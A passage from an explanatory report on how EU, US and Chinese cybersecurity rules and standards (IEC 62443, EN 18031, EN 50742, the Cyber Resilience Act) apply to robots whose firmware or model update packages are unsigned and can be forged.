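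A supplier that claims to "comply with IEC 62443" should name the part and the level. Part 4-1 covers how the supplier develops its products, so a certificate for that part alone doesn't show that the robot verifies its firmware or model updates.

EN 18031 supports the cybersecurity rules that have applied to internet-connected radio equipment since August 2025. These rules usually cover robots with Wi-Fi. The standard accepts digital signatures, secure communication or access control as ways to protect updates. A maker could therefore meet the standard by securing the download connection well and still ship a robot that accepts a forged update from a USB stick, if the maker can justify its controls on USB updates.

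IBF Solutions describes EN 50742 as a way to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation. The standard covers whether outside interference can compromise a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions. A buyer should ask whether the maker applied it to the decision model or only to the safety controller.

### The rules applied to an unsigned package

Suppose a maker sells a robot in the EU with the update package design described in CVE-2026-1442, where anyone who extracts the key material from one robot can forge an update.

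| From | What would probably happen | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | The robot would struggle to meet EN 18031's update clause | Whether other controls on delivery make up for the missing signature |
| 11 September 2026 | The maker would have to report an attack that used the flaw | Whether it would recognise one |
| 20 January 2027 | New robots would fail section 1.1.9 if a package could replace safety-critical software | Whether the VLA is safety-critical |
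| 11 December 2027 | New robots would fail the duties on integrity and secure updates | Which replacement method would be sufficient |

A published demonstration doesn't by itself trigger the reporting duty, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. But from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also forbid the maker from selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. The maker of a robot that technicians update from USB sticks would have a weak case for arguing that the flaw isn't exploitable. It might reply that nobody has publicly shown how to deliver a forged package unnoticed, and that the Act counts only flaws an attacker can use under practical conditions.

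A court or authority would probably reject a maker's argument that a technician authorised a forged package by starting its installation, because the technician meant to install the maker's release.

The December 2027 date applies to each robot sold, so a robot first sold after that date must comply even if its design is older. Robots already on the market by then are exempt from the new design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them. The warehouse operator's existing 50 robots could therefore lawfully keep their unsigned packages under this Act. If the operator wants those robots to check signatures, it will have to negotiate for that.

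### The United States and China

The United States appears to have no general federal rule on how a robot must check its updates. Medical robots are an exception, because Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to plan for handling flaws, provide updates and supply a software bill of materials. California requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features but doesn't specify signed updates.

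China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products require makers to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. This duty applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, unlike the EU's. China also has a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, but it doesn't cover humanoids or warehouse robots.
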